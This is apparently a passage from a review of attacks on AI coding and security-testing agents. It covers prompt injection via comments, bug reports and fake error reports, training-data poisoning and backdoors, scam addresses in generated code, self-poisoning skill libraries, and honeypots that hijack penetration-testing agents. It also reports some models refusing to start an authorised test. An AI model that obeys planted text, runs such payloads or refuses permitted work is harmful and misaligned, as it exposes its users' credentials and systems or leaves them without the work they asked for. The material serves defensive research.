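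The organisers wrote 41 scenarios, 15 of them for coding agents. In a coding scenario, the agent worked on an innocent task in a software project, such as fixing a bug. The participant could write text in one place that an outsider might plausibly control, such as a comment, a configuration file or the description of a proposed change. The participant won by getting the agent to take a specified harmful action, such as adding a back door to the code. In most scenarios, the agent's final message also had to give no sign that anything was wrong.

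After the organisers removed duplicates, 8,648 of 271,588 attempts had succeeded, or about 3.2 percent. Some attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded less often against coding agents (2.51 percent) than against agents that operate a screen (3.13 percent) or agents that use other tools (4.82 percent). The organisers suggest that their coding scenarios, which they based on real transcripts, may have resembled the models' safety training.

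These rates understate how often the agents did harm, because an attack usually had to stay hidden to count as successful. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 percent of attempts, and in roughly half of those its final message also met the remaining conditions for success. A back door is a problem for a developer even if the agent openly admits adding it, though the admission makes it easier to fix.

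In other respects the competition favoured the attackers. They could see the agent's conversation, knew which action to aim for, and could try again as often as they liked. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound for single-turn attacks. The results don't estimate how often agents are compromised in everyday use, where most files contain no attack. But an attacker needs only one success, and participants broke even Claude Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios.

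Many successful attacks also worked on models other than the one they were written for. The organisers reran 2,679 of them against all the models. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44 and 81 percent of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. One family of nearly identical texts succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. An attacker who doesn't know which assistant a developer uses can therefore prepare one text and expect it to work on several.

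The models in the competition date from 2025, and developers have since published better figures in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. These figures depend heavily on how many tries the attacker gets. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for a set of especially strong attacks, which succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7 percent chance, at least one of a hundred would succeed more than 99 percent of the time. The lower observed figure suggests that the model resists some attacks almost every time and is vulnerable to others.

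The setting matters at least as much. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that attackers failed in all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, they succeeded within 200 attempts in 78.6 percent of cases, or 57.1 percent with extra safeguards.

Newer models resist these attacks better. Digital Applied (2026) cites the June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, in which adaptive attacks (ones that change in response to failure) succeeded against coding agents 0.41 percent of the time. The rate for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 was 2.09 percent. An even earlier model had a rate of zero in February, probably because the attacks in that test were easier, which is a good reason not to compare figures from different cards too closely. The Decoder reports that on Gray Swan's general benchmark, the success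 rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8 to 2.0 percent for Claude Opus 5. Attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent in Anthropic's own software failed in all 129 test scenarios.

OpenAI's figures have also improved, if its two rounds of tests are comparable. In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on an average of 3.77 percent of indirect attacks, according to TechRepublic. Its successor, GPT-6 Sol, scored 97.13 percent in October, a failure rate of 2.87 percent (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*).

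### From a planted sentence to a generated test

All these results come from code completion and from agents doing other kinds of work, so applying them to generated tests takes some inference. However, the routes by which hostile text could reach a test are easy to trace, and the image parser with the unchecked width can illustrate all of them.

A planted comment can mislead a model without giving it an order. It might falsely state that another part of the program has already rejected images wider than some limit. If the model relies on that statement, it may not test wider images, and the test suite will pass without revealing the flaw in how the program handles them. A comment could also describe the faulty behaviour as intended. The model may then write a test oracle that accepts this behaviour, and the test will fail only when somebody fixes the bug.

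False statements of this kind may be harder to resist than commands. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) had five models turn source material such as data sheets and maintenance notes into industrial paperwork, including safety summaries and inspection reports. They placed hostile text either in the source document or at the end of the prompt, and 65.1 percent of 3,000 attacks succeeded. Attempts to falsify a fact succeeded most often, at 74 to 97 percent depending on the task. Attempts to override the original instructions succeeded least often, at 47.7 percent overall. No override worked on the most resistant model, a version of Claude Sonnet, but 45 percent of falsifications did.

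Hostile text at the end of the prompt is a weak test of whether a model confuses sources, because the model might reasonably take it as a correction from the user. But attacks inside the documents also succeeded 57 percent of the time. Watson and colleagues suggest that a request to correct a fact resembles normal use. A language model writing tests is in a similar position, since it often can learn what the program should do only from the project's own comments and documentation.

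A bug report can do more harm, because developers often want the agent to follow it. A typical report describes a crash, attaches an image and lists steps to reproduce the problem. An agent that turns the report into a test has to carry out those steps or write code that does. If a step reads a password file or downloads a program, it may end up in the test's set-up code and run again on every machine that runs the suite. This can happen even when the model doesn't mistake a stranger for the user, because the user, who hasn't read the stranger's instructions, asked the model to follow them.

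Error messages that seem to come entirely from the developer's own program often repeat parts of its input. If the image parser fails on a picture and prints the picture's caption in the error message, whoever wrote the caption has written part of that message. An agent uses error messages to decide what to try next, so an instruction in the caption could influence that decision.

*New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) describes a similar attack using error reports, demonstrated in June 2026 by Tenet Security, a company that specialises in protecting agents. Many websites use a service called Sentry to collect reports of errors in their visitors' browsers, so almost anybody must be able to submit a report. Tenet submitted false reports formatted to look like Sentry's own advice on repairs. When a developer asked a coding agent to fix the outstanding errors,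 the agent fetched a false report along with the real ones and ran the recommended code with all the developer's permissions.

Tenet reports that the attack succeeded in 85 percent of cases, in tests covering more than 100 real targets and several popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. The agents ran the code even when prompted to ignore untrusted data. Tenet also found 2,388 organisations whose error collection was vulnerable to the same attack.

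The 85 percent figure comes from a security vendor that developed the attack itself, and it is far above the rates in the system cards. One likely reason is that the planted text fitted the task so well, since the developer had asked for repairs and the false report offered one. In many prompt injection tests, the planted text tells an agent to do something its user clearly wouldn't want, which makes the attack easier to detect. Generated tests are closer to Tenet's case, because testing normally involves setting up files, installing libraries and running unfamiliar code. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes another attack that ended in unauthorised code execution, this time against agents searching for vulnerabilities.

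### Training models to rank instructions by source

Developers could try to make the model itself resist such attacks. In 2024 Wallace and colleagues proposed training models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the system prompt above the user and the user above tool output. Other researchers have retrained models to treat instructions and data as separate channels, or have marked untrusted passages in the context so that the model is less likely to follow instructions in them.

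Munir and colleagues favour this approach because it works before the code is written. A check on finished code can stop only what it detects, and the best single check in their study missed about a third of the vulnerable completions. Training also helps developers who don't read the files their assistant imports, which is probably most developers on most days. Because the defence is built into the model, each company that builds a coding tool with it doesn't have to develop its own.

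Models resist attacks best when the labels alone determine which instructions to follow. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 percent of direct attacks, in which a user tried to override higher-priority instructions, and on more than 3 percent of indirect attacks. A model facing a hostile user can apply a simple rule, because the system prompt outranks everything the user writes. With a bug report, it has to use the contents, following some steps and rejecting others that have the same label.

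Special training against injections has not been enough on its own. Meta's SecAlign-70B, named after a training method meant to resist these attacks, was one of the open-weight models in the competition, and that group was generally more vulnerable than the Claude and GPT models. Robustness seemed to depend more on a model's family and training than on its general ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a hard science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5 percent of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8 percent against Kimi K2.

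Ye and colleagues raise the more basic objection that if a model can't reliably tell where text came from, training can only teach it to treat familiar attacks as suspicious. An attacker can then search for unfamiliar wording. The training also affects legitimate requests. A model trained to treat instructions to upload files as suspicious will sometimes refuse its own user, and one trained to treat unusual set-up steps the same way would write poor security tests.

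The recent system cards are some evidence against the claim that models only memorise old attacks. The attackers in the coding test of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could adapt, and they still succeeded less than 1 percent of the time. But people have repeatedly broken models that scored almost perfectly on benchmarks, and an automated attacker may miss what a determined person would find. Role probes could help to test the claim. If they show that a newly trained model still represents a stranger's command as its user's, its good scores probably come from recognising known attacks, and a new wording may succeed.

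According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Dziemian and colleagues recommend designing the system surrounding the model so that untrusted text cannot determine what an agent does, and restricting what the agent can do. For a test-writing agent, that could mean letting it read a stranger's bug report in a session without network access or live credentials.

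## Poisoned training data, public code and agent memory

Hostile material can also outlast a single session if it gets into a model's training data, the public code and web pages that models learn from or look up, or the tools that an agent stores for later use. An attacker needs different access to reach each of these, and different people have to clean them up.

### Backdoors in training data

To poison training data, an attacker only has to get text into a collection that someone else will train on. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from model poisoning, in which the attacker also controls the training procedure and gives the victim the trained model.

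Many poisoning attacks plant a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when its input contains a trigger, such as an odd string of characters. Because the model otherwise behaves normally, ordinary tests are likely to miss the backdoor. An attacker can also poison a code model without a trigger, by adding training examples that complete common functions with insecure code. The model then tends to write the insecure version when given a similar task.

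Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, describe how these attacks developed. In 2021 Schuster and colleagues showed that poisoned files could make a code-completion model suggest insecure code in contexts the attacker chose. The files contained the insecure code in plain view, so a scanner for known flaws could find it. Two attacks from 2024, TrojanPuzzle and CodeBreaker, disguised this code so that such scanners were less likely to recognise it.

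Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, while 100 were not. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger. They trained 72 models from scratch and gave the larger ones proportionally more text, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the largest models' training data. Researchers had assumed for years that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model means an enormous amount of text.

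Gibberish output is a nuisance, but it doesn't give an attacker access to a system. The team chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. They didn't test whether the backdoor would survive post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German.

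In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) did test survival, using a more dangerous behaviour. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens (word fragments) of web text, of which 0.1 percent was poison. They then used clean post-training to turn each model into an agent that works in a terminal. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download a script from a fixed address and run it. The attacker can replace the script at any time, so the same backdoor can do new kinds of harm long after training.

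One trigger was a folder path containing a particular company's name, which could easily occur in a user's own request. With this trigger, the largest model produced the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7 percent of prompts. With a rare string of characters hidden in text the agent read, it did so for 10.5 percent. The chance in a single session is lower in both cases. On prompts without a trigger, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06 percent of attempts. They also did as well as clean models on general benchmarks.

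The two studies seem to disagree about how much poison an attacker needs. At 0.1 percent, Hu and colleagues' models saw roughly half a million poisoned documents. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the largest model produced the command for only 1.4 percent of prompts, in a single training run. So the 250 documents that were enough to make models produce gibberish are probably too few to cause a reliable harmful action that survives post-training. But Hu and colleagues didn't test small amounts of poison with the folder-path trigger, which was by far the stronger one. Success with that trigger rose steeply with model size, from 13.1 percent for the smallest model to 51.9 and then 92.7 percent. Nobody knows whether the trend continues in commercial models that are hundreds of times larger.

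An attacker who can poison only a few training samples may succeed more often by choosing them carefully. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (Lee, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) reports a selection method that raised attack success rates at very low poisoning ratios on three coding tasks.

An attacker can get poisoned documents into training data without access to a developer's systems. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27 percent of one widely used training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) shows that attackers can also use public discussion areas on other people's web pages. Developers clean the text they collect, so a planted comment reaches the training data only if it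 survives the cleaning. The paper offers a method for estimating how often that happens.

### Scanning a finished model

A company that uses someone else's code model usually can't inspect the training data. Yan and colleagues built CodeScan, a scanner that needs neither the data nor the trigger. It relies on the fact that once a poisoned model has written the first token of the insecure code, the model tends to write the rest even without the trigger.

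CodeScan takes 20 ordinary unfinished functions, adds the same token to the end of each and collects the model's completions. It compares the structure of the completions, ignoring details such as variable names. If many of them share a structure, a second language model checks the shared code for one particular vulnerability. CodeScan then moves on to the next token in the vocabulary.

The researchers tested the scanner on 117 models, most of which they had poisoned themselves. Its average F1 score, which combines the share of poisoned models it caught with the share of its alarms that were right, was about 0.98 out of 1. It wrongly flagged 2 of the 27 clean models (7.4 percent), while BAIT, an earlier scanner designed for general language models, wrongly flagged 70.4 percent. BAIT looks for repeated wording, which is also common in harmless code.

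BAIT is a weak baseline for code, however. When Yan and colleagues gave the completions directly to the second language model, without comparing their structure, it detected every poisoned model and wrongly flagged 11.1 percent of the clean ones. The researchers helped this simpler method by supplying the correct first token if a six-hour limit ran out. Still, the main benefit of the structural comparison seems to be speed, since it cut the average scan from nearly three hours to about one.

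CodeScan users must name the kind of vulnerability in advance. A scan for code that skips certificate checks would not find a backdoor that downloads a script. The poisoned models were also fairly easy cases, since 1 to 5 percent of the data in their last round of training was poisoned.

If a scan finds something, the user can only switch to another model. Whoever trains the model can retrain it on cleaned data or try to weaken the poisoned behaviour with further training. Deleting the original web page has no effect on models that have already learned from it. Chen, Saba and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scam2Prompt* that the poisoned text may also stay in the collected data and go into the next model.

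### Scam addresses in generated code

In November 2024 a ChatGPT user lost about $2,500 in cryptocurrency to an attack that used no backdoor or trigger. The user had asked for a script to buy tokens on a trading platform. The platform had no official programming interface for trading, but scammers had published documentation for a fake one on GitHub, Stack Exchange, Medium and Postman. ChatGPT wrote a script that sent the private key of the user's wallet to the scammers.

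The script had syntax errors at first, so the user debugged it with ChatGPT over several rounds but didn't question the address. The wallet was empty within 30 minutes of the final version running. A generated test that calls a fake service would expose the test's credentials in the same way.

Chen and colleagues built Scam2Prompt to find out whether this was an isolated incident. They started with about 307,000 entries from two lists of known scam web addresses and kept the 28,570 whose pages they could still read. A program extracted the visible text from each page, and a language model then wrote programming tasks that might plausibly use what the page offered. For a page that advertised a fake price service, the task could be to write a script that fetches a token's current price.

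Four production models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-4-Scout and DeepSeek-V3) wrote code for about 265,000 such tasks. They had no search engine or other outside source, so the addresses in their code came from their training, the prompt or guesswork. A program counted as malicious if any of three services that track malicious websites flagged an address in it. Three of the researchers then read the prompts that had led to malicious code and kept those that at least two of them judged to be normal requests from a developer.

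On average, 4.24 percent of the programs contained a malicious address. The rate ranged from 3.19 to 5.94 percent, depending on which model wrote the task and which wrote the code. The rate is presumably much lower in everyday programming, because every task in the study was modelled on a scam page. But the requests themselves were harmless, so a developer who made one would have had no reason to expect a malicious address.

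The researchers then collected 1,377 prompts that had led all four models to write malicious code and gave them to seven models released in 2025.

| Model | Malicious code, share of all prompts | Blocked by content filter | Malicious code, share of completed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.9% | 40.2% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5 | 22.0% | 1.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.3% | 8.4% | 37.8% |
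| Grok Code Fast 1 | 43.4% | 1.3% | 44.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.4% | 0.1% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 45.6% | 0.2% | 45.9% |
| DeepSeek-Chat-V3.1 | 47.3% | 0.9% | 47.9% |

Content filters account for most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead. Among completed answers, the difference between it and GPT-5 was not statistically significant. The filter also blocked two in five of the requests that people had judged ordinary, which would make the model tiresome to use for this kind of work.

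Chen and colleagues describe these rates as the result of a stress test, since they chose prompts that had led earlier models to write malicious addresses. Chance played a part in that choice. GPT-4o had failed on every prompt before, but when they tested it again for a later comparison, it wrote malicious addresses for only 50 percent of them. Some of the newer models' apparent improvement may therefore come from the selection. About a quarter of the prompts mentioned a scam address or domain that a model could have copied, but leaving these out only lowers GPT-5's rate from 22.0 to 20.6 percent and raises DeepSeek's from 47.3 to 48.8 percent.

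General-purpose safety filters caught few of the 3,452 malicious programs when run on the finished code. OpenAI's moderation service flagged none, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 8.4 percent. These filters are designed to detect offensive or dangerous content, and a short script that contacts a web service looks harmless unless the filter can recognize the address. Letting GPT-4o search the web and instructing it to check every address reduced its rate from 50 to 29 percent.

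Chen and colleagues recommend a simpler check, which is to look up every address in generated code in a list of malicious sites before the user sees the code. They knew of no production model that came with such a check. It would miss some scam sites, because the models also wrote addresses of scam sites that were not on the researchers' lists. The maintainers of one major list later confirmed 62 of these and added them.

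The scammers needed only accounts on popular websites. In August 2025, nine months after the theft, their fake service was still running under a slightly different address.

### Fake exploits that attack their users

Security researchers often search GitHub for proof-of-concept exploits (PoCs) of known vulnerabilities. El Yadmani, The and Gadyatskaya (2022), in *Beyond the Surface*, call a PoC malicious if it does something hostile besides exploiting the vulnerability it names, typically attacking the person who runs it. They searched 47,285 repositories for signs of malicious code, such as hidden code, infected program files and contact with known malicious addresses, and found them in 899, or 1.9 percent.

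Bitdefender's *Thousands of PoC exploits on GitHub are laced with malware, study shows* still gives a much higher figure, 10.3 percent, from the first version of the same study, which the researchers revised in 2023. Their follow-up, *SecurePoC* (El Yadmani, The and Gadyatskaya, 2025), removed duplicates, covered more years and classed 508 of 20,423 unique repositories, or 2.5 percent, as likely malicious.

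Malicious PoCs are hard to detect because legitimate ones also look like malware. A legitimate exploit may open a remote connection or gain extra privileges, and virus scanners flag both behaviors. The first study found that stars and copies on GitHub did not distinguish malicious repositories from legitimate ones either.

The attackers are still active. SC Media's *New ChocoPoC trojan targets security researchers with fake exploit code* (2026) describes at least seven fake PoC repositories for high-profile vulnerabilities. The malware was in a separate package that the PoC installed, so reading the PoC itself would not have revealed it. The malware stole passwords, browser cookies and files. One of the packages had about 2,400 downloads, though not all of them necessarily led to infections. In November, Paganini's *Fake GitHub Security Tools Infect Over 2,000 PCs With Malware* (2026) reported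 a similar campaign that used fake security tools.

It is unclear whether language models reproduce such malware from memory. The two GitHub studies counted repositories and did not measure what models learn from them. Scam2Prompt makes this kind of reproduction plausible, because fake exploits, like fake trading services, are written to match what people search for. But an address is a short string, and a model would have to reproduce much more to write working malware.

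There is better evidence that agents find and use malicious repositories. Ahmed (2026), in *Fake GitHub Repo Tricks AI Agents Into Installing SolanaCry Malware*, reports that a fake repository led coding agents to install malware that gave attackers remote access to developers' Windows computers. The models' training data hardly mattered, because the agents fetched the malicious code while working.

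GitHub can remove a malicious repository once somebody reports it. All 130 phishing repositories reported to GitHub as part of *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (2024) were gone by August 2025. Copies may outlast the original, though. Robin The (2026), in *Exploring the landscape of CVE-related Proof-of-Concepts published on GitHub*, examined more than 93,000 PoC repositories and found that most were forks, which are copies made under other users' accounts. Removing a repository also does not clean a computer that has already run the code.

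### Skills that an agent copies into its own library

Some coding agents save the small programs they write, called skills, and reuse them later. A skill might run a project's tests or read its configuration files. At the start of a task, the agent searches its library for skills that fit, and afterwards it may add a new one. Strangers can also contribute to many of these libraries.

*EVOMAL* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can spread a payload. The attacker publishes a few skills that look like ordinary helpers but also steal credentials, and needs no access to the model, its training data or its prompts. The agent reads one of these skills as an example, without having to run it, and copies the payload into a similar skill of its own. It then saves the new skill under a name it chooses and runs it. The researchers call this self-poisoning.

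The test library contained 232 harmless skills and eight planted ones. Six models each worked on 153 real software problems. For every problem, the agent saw the five skills whose descriptions matched best and had to write a reusable tool. The self-poisoning rate, the share of problems after which the library contained a new malicious skill, ranged from 20.3 percent for GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.7 to 41.8 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

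The rate is the product of how often an agent sees a planted skill and how often it then copies it. A separate search program picked the five skills, so the share of cases with at least one planted skill among them was 78.4 percent regardless of the model. DeepSeek copied a planted skill in 53.3 percent of the cases where it saw one, which gives a rate of 41.8 percent (0.784 × 0.533). GPT-OSS did so in 25.9 percent. Nearly all the copied payloads ran and contacted the server that stood in for the attacker's.

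The planted skills were written to encourage copying. Without that encouragement, DeepSeek still copied the payload in 11.1 percent of cases because it used the example as a template. Bigger models were not consistently safer or more vulnerable than smaller ones.

Wu and colleagues raised the rate by rewriting the planted skills' descriptions to suit one type of task. The highest rate was 86.7 percent, for Qwen3-Coder-Next, but it comes from only 15 tasks. A control with no payload scored 46.7 percent on the same tasks, so the measure evidently includes some harmless copying. Across all three types of task they tried, the rates were between 35.3 and 63.5 percent.

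To see how long the infection lasts, the researchers removed everything the attacker had planted after the initial round, then ran five more. After each round, they replaced half the library with skills the agent had just written. Three of the six models stayed infected. Qwen3's copying rate rose to 68 percent because it was now copying from its own earlier copies, which were general enough to match many later tasks. DeepSeek had copied most at first but quickly returned to normal, because its skills were so specific to one task that the search never picked them again.

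Removing the attacker's skills from a public marketplace may therefore come too late. The operator has to find the copies in the agent's library, which have new names and appear to be the agent's own work. Existing detectors did badly even on the planted originals. A blocklist of names missed all of them, and a classifier designed to detect injections also flagged 47 percent of harmless skills. A fixed instruction in the system prompt not to copy such code worked much better, cutting the self-poisoning rate to 6.7 percent or less with no significant loss in completed tasks. However, the instruction works only if the model follows it.

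The experiment made infection easier than it would usually be. The agent had to write a new tool for every problem, and half the library changed in each round. The planted skills also made up about 3 percent of the library, whereas Wu and colleagues cite an audit of 98,380 skills from public marketplaces that found 157 malicious ones, or 0.16 percent. The results apply only to agents that write and store executable tools, not to those that load written instructions or call tools that others provide.

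### How far filtering the training data would help

Filtering training data well protects everyone who uses the model, including people who never check its output. This looks practical for scam addresses, since lists of them already exist and a program can search the training text for every entry. Chen and colleagues recommend this kind of cleaning and suggest also removing the addresses their own tests uncovered.

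But the filter would have to be very thorough. If an attacker plants 2,500 documents and the filter catches 90 percent, 250 remain, which was enough for the gibberish backdoor. Hu and colleagues also found that poison written as ordinary technical prose worked better than poison that imitated a conversation with an agent, and ordinary prose gives a filter less to look for. A filter based on known scam addresses would have missed the 62 that were not yet on the list.

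Even a perfect filter on training data would not protect an agent that looks things up, because the agent can find and install code from a repository created after its model was trained. The EVOMAL attack doesn't involve training data. The six models copied malicious skills because they were following an example, which developers want models to do, and cleaner training data would probably not have changed that.

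Hu and colleagues conclude that checking an agent's commands before they run is more practical than trying to guarantee clean data.

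## Security-testing agents attacked by their targets

Checking an agent's commands before they run works best when a hostile command looks out of place. Few commands look out of place in a penetration test, because the user has asked the agent to scan networks, try passwords and run exploits. The agent also chooses each step based on what the target sends back, so whoever controls the target writes much of the agent's context.

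### Why the agent can't refuse suspicious content

Suppose a company hires a tester to examine a website where customers upload pictures, and the tester gives the job to an AI agent. In the source of one page, the agent finds a note about a weakness in the site, followed by an encoded string. The note may come from a careless developer, an earlier intruder, or someone who expects an AI tester and wants it to run whatever the string contains. It could look the same in all three cases. A human tester would decode the string, and an agent that declined to would miss the kind of evidence the company is paying for.

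T Y and Nath (2026), in *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents*, compare 20 such systems and call one of their difficulties "policy proximity", meaning that an authorised command and an unauthorised one may be almost identical. For example, scanning the client's server is part of the job, but running the same scan on a neighbour's server is an intrusion. They add that most guardrails, the checks developers add to block a model's unsafe inputs or actions, were built for chatbots, on the assumption that a person is watching, input comes from a trusted channel and the model produces only text.

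A model has no firm boundary between data and instructions, so an agent may obey a suspicious string that it could, in principle, examine without obeying. Testers also often have to run something to learn whether it works.

### Fourteen attacks on one framework

Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, tested how easily a web server can take over an agent sent to attack it. They used CAI, an open-source framework in which language models scan systems, look for flaws and exploit them. Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, which develops CAI. Rynning, of Oracle, had reported the original weakness.

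In the researchers' demonstration, the agent asked the server for basic information and got an ordinary reply. It then fetched the page, where an encoded command had been planted in text made to look like a vulnerability notice. The agent reported that it had found a weakness and decoded the command. It was preparing to run the command, which would have given the server's owner control of the tester's machine, when the researchers intervened. The sequence took less than 20 seconds.

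The researchers wrote 14 variants of the attack and tried each one ten times. Their headline success rate of 100 percent means every variant worked at least once. Of the 140 attempts, 128 (91.4 percent) succeeded, and the least successful type of attack worked seven times in ten. The researchers describe the agents as unprotected, but also mention that the variants first worked while an earlier set of guardrails was switched on.

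CAI had also put labels around everything a server returned, telling the model to treat it as data, but the agent still followed the planted text. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning think the model took the labels as a sign that the content was trustworthy. They don't compare attacks with and without labels, so their results don't show that the labels made the attack worse. The failure fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that models judge who is speaking more by how a text sounds than by its label.

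### The four-layer defence

The researchers then added four layers of protection to CAI.

1. The agent's commands run in a disposable container, which limits the damage if an attack succeeds.
2. The tool that fetches web content searches it for phrases typical of injections. If it finds any, the model gets an error message in place of the page. External content also gets a label saying that it is only data.
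3. A filter stops the agent from saving scripts that would unpack and run a disguised command.
4. Further checks, some using fixed patterns and some using AI, examine what goes into the model and which commands come out.

With these layers in place, none of the 140 attempts succeeded. The checks added an average of 12.3 milliseconds (given as "under 12" in the paper's summary) and raised processor use from 23.4 to 25.1 percent.

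The summary also gives a false-positive rate below 0.1 percent, but the paper describes no test that produced this figure. False positives are especially harmful in penetration testing because agents have to read pages full of attack code and error messages, and a filter that wrongly flags such a page as an injection hides the evidence from them.

None of the 140 attempts succeeded, but they covered only 14 different attacks, and the same people chose the attacks and designed the filters. Nobody revised an attack after seeing the defence. A call to a language model usually takes far longer than 12 milliseconds, so the filters probably relied mostly on simple pattern matching, which catches only wording that somebody anticipated.

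Such patterns, if tuned to attacks that openly tell an agent to break its rules, would miss many that hide the request in legitimate-looking material, such as an email with an attached voice transcript. In a public competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, participants made 50,086 open attempts and 103,305 hidden ones, and 3.4 percent of each kind succeeded. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning call their own protection fragile and expect new model capabilities to open ways around it.

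### Planted files and false answers

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues, June 2026) comes closest to an outside test. It examined 12 open-source penetration-testing agents, including CAI, with any optional guardrails switched on. The researchers found that models now recognise most classic injections, so instead they built honeypots, decoy systems set up to be attacked, and left files there that an agent would seem to need for its task. The agents downloaded the files, inspected them, found nothing wrong and ran them, which gave the researchers control of the environment where the agents execute commands.

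This happened in 176 of 180 runs, or 97.8 percent. The runs covered ten of the agents, three honeypots and six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In the other four runs, the model refused to begin the penetration test, which kept the testers safe but left them without a test.

The attack differed from the one on CAI in 2025, so this is not a replication. The automated runs used copies of each agent's prompts and tools, rebuilt in a common framework, which makes them better evidence about the models than about any product's own filters. The researchers work for Cracken, a company that sells security-testing software. Still, a filter that searches for planted instructions finds nothing when the target hasn't planted any, so the four-layer defence would have to rely mainly on its container.

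A target can also mislead a testing agent without taking control of anything. In *ATOBench*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) altered some of the responses that a deliberately vulnerable practice shop sent to agents. One alteration made a successful break-in through the login form look like a failed login. Another removed evidence from the token the shop issues after login. Five models completed 450 runs, half of them with unaltered responses.

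When the shop disguised the break-in with a false login answer, the agents took a median of 14 extra actions, but no model recovered a properly supported finding. A client could therefore get a clean report on a vulnerable system. The missing token evidence had much less effect. In 44 of the 45 altered runs in which an agent obtained that evidence, the final report included it with proper support. But this case was easier, because the shop altered the token only once and a second login restored the evidence, whereas it gave the false login answer every time it detected the attack.

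One possible defence is to restrict the input an agent receives from its target. *AttackPilot* (2025) describes an agent that attacks machine-learning services and completed all its attacks despite a standard set of injections. Its designers attribute this to letting only one component receive input from the target, in a structured form that keeps only the relevant details. However, the injections only tried to divert the agent to detecting spam, and a fixed structure suits a narrow task better than an open-ended search for flaws.

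Newer penetration-testing agents keep memories, exchange messages with other agents and call outside tools, and T Y and Nath treat each of these as another route for attack. A false note in memory can mislead later tests, and one compromised agent can mislead its partners. They rate 15 of the 20 systems they reviewed as highly exposed to attacks through what the model reads, and none as having low exposure. They based these ratings on published descriptions of the systems, not on attacks against them.

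Guardrails exist for each of these routes, but they mostly protect one component at a time. A check on memory, for example, won't detect a series of tool calls that are individually harmless but harmful together. T Y and Nath recommend guardrails that assess a command by its purpose, its likely effect and the limits of the tester's authorisation. They say no existing benchmark would show whether such guardrails work.

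Pasquini and colleagues assume that a hostile target will eventually control the environment where the agent runs its commands. They recommend keeping all passwords and keys out of that environment and treating any file that comes back from it as potentially malicious, including the agent's own proof-of-concept scripts.

### Traps set for hostile agents

Defenders can exploit the same weaknesses. In October 2024 three research groups proposed planting prompt injections for attacking agents to read. Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, put them on a public honeypot to find out which visitors were language models. Heckel and Weller (2024), in *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats*, placed them in the text that a service shows to anyone who scans it, to make an attack fail as early as possible. Mantis, the system in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (2024), could also lead an agent to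 compromise its operator's machine.

Such injections have become less effective. In November 2026, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (*Say Shibboleth*, 2026) had five models, including Claude Opus 5, attack a decoy server containing a well-known injection that asked the agent to identify itself. No model gave its own name in 30 runs. The researchers assessed the agents' reactions in 21 runs, excluding those in which the agent had seen a machine name containing the word "trap". All 21 agents recognised the injection, and 12 concluded from it that they were in a trap. A newly written injection might work better than a published one.

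The same team got the right model name in 14 of 15 runs without any injection, by making the name a required field in the procedure for connecting to the server. Because models differ in writing style, the team's traps also require short pieces of writing, such as a note justifying a change. Name and style together identified the right model out of 15 in 90 to 92 percent of runs. When the researchers told six models to give a false name, nearly all the agents did so, but style still identified the right model 77 percent of the time.

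Other traps are designed to keep the attacker busy. *AgentSnare* (2026) adds decoys as an agent explores, to steer it away from the real target, and *AgentTrap* (2026) adapts a honeypot's replies to what the agent has done so far.

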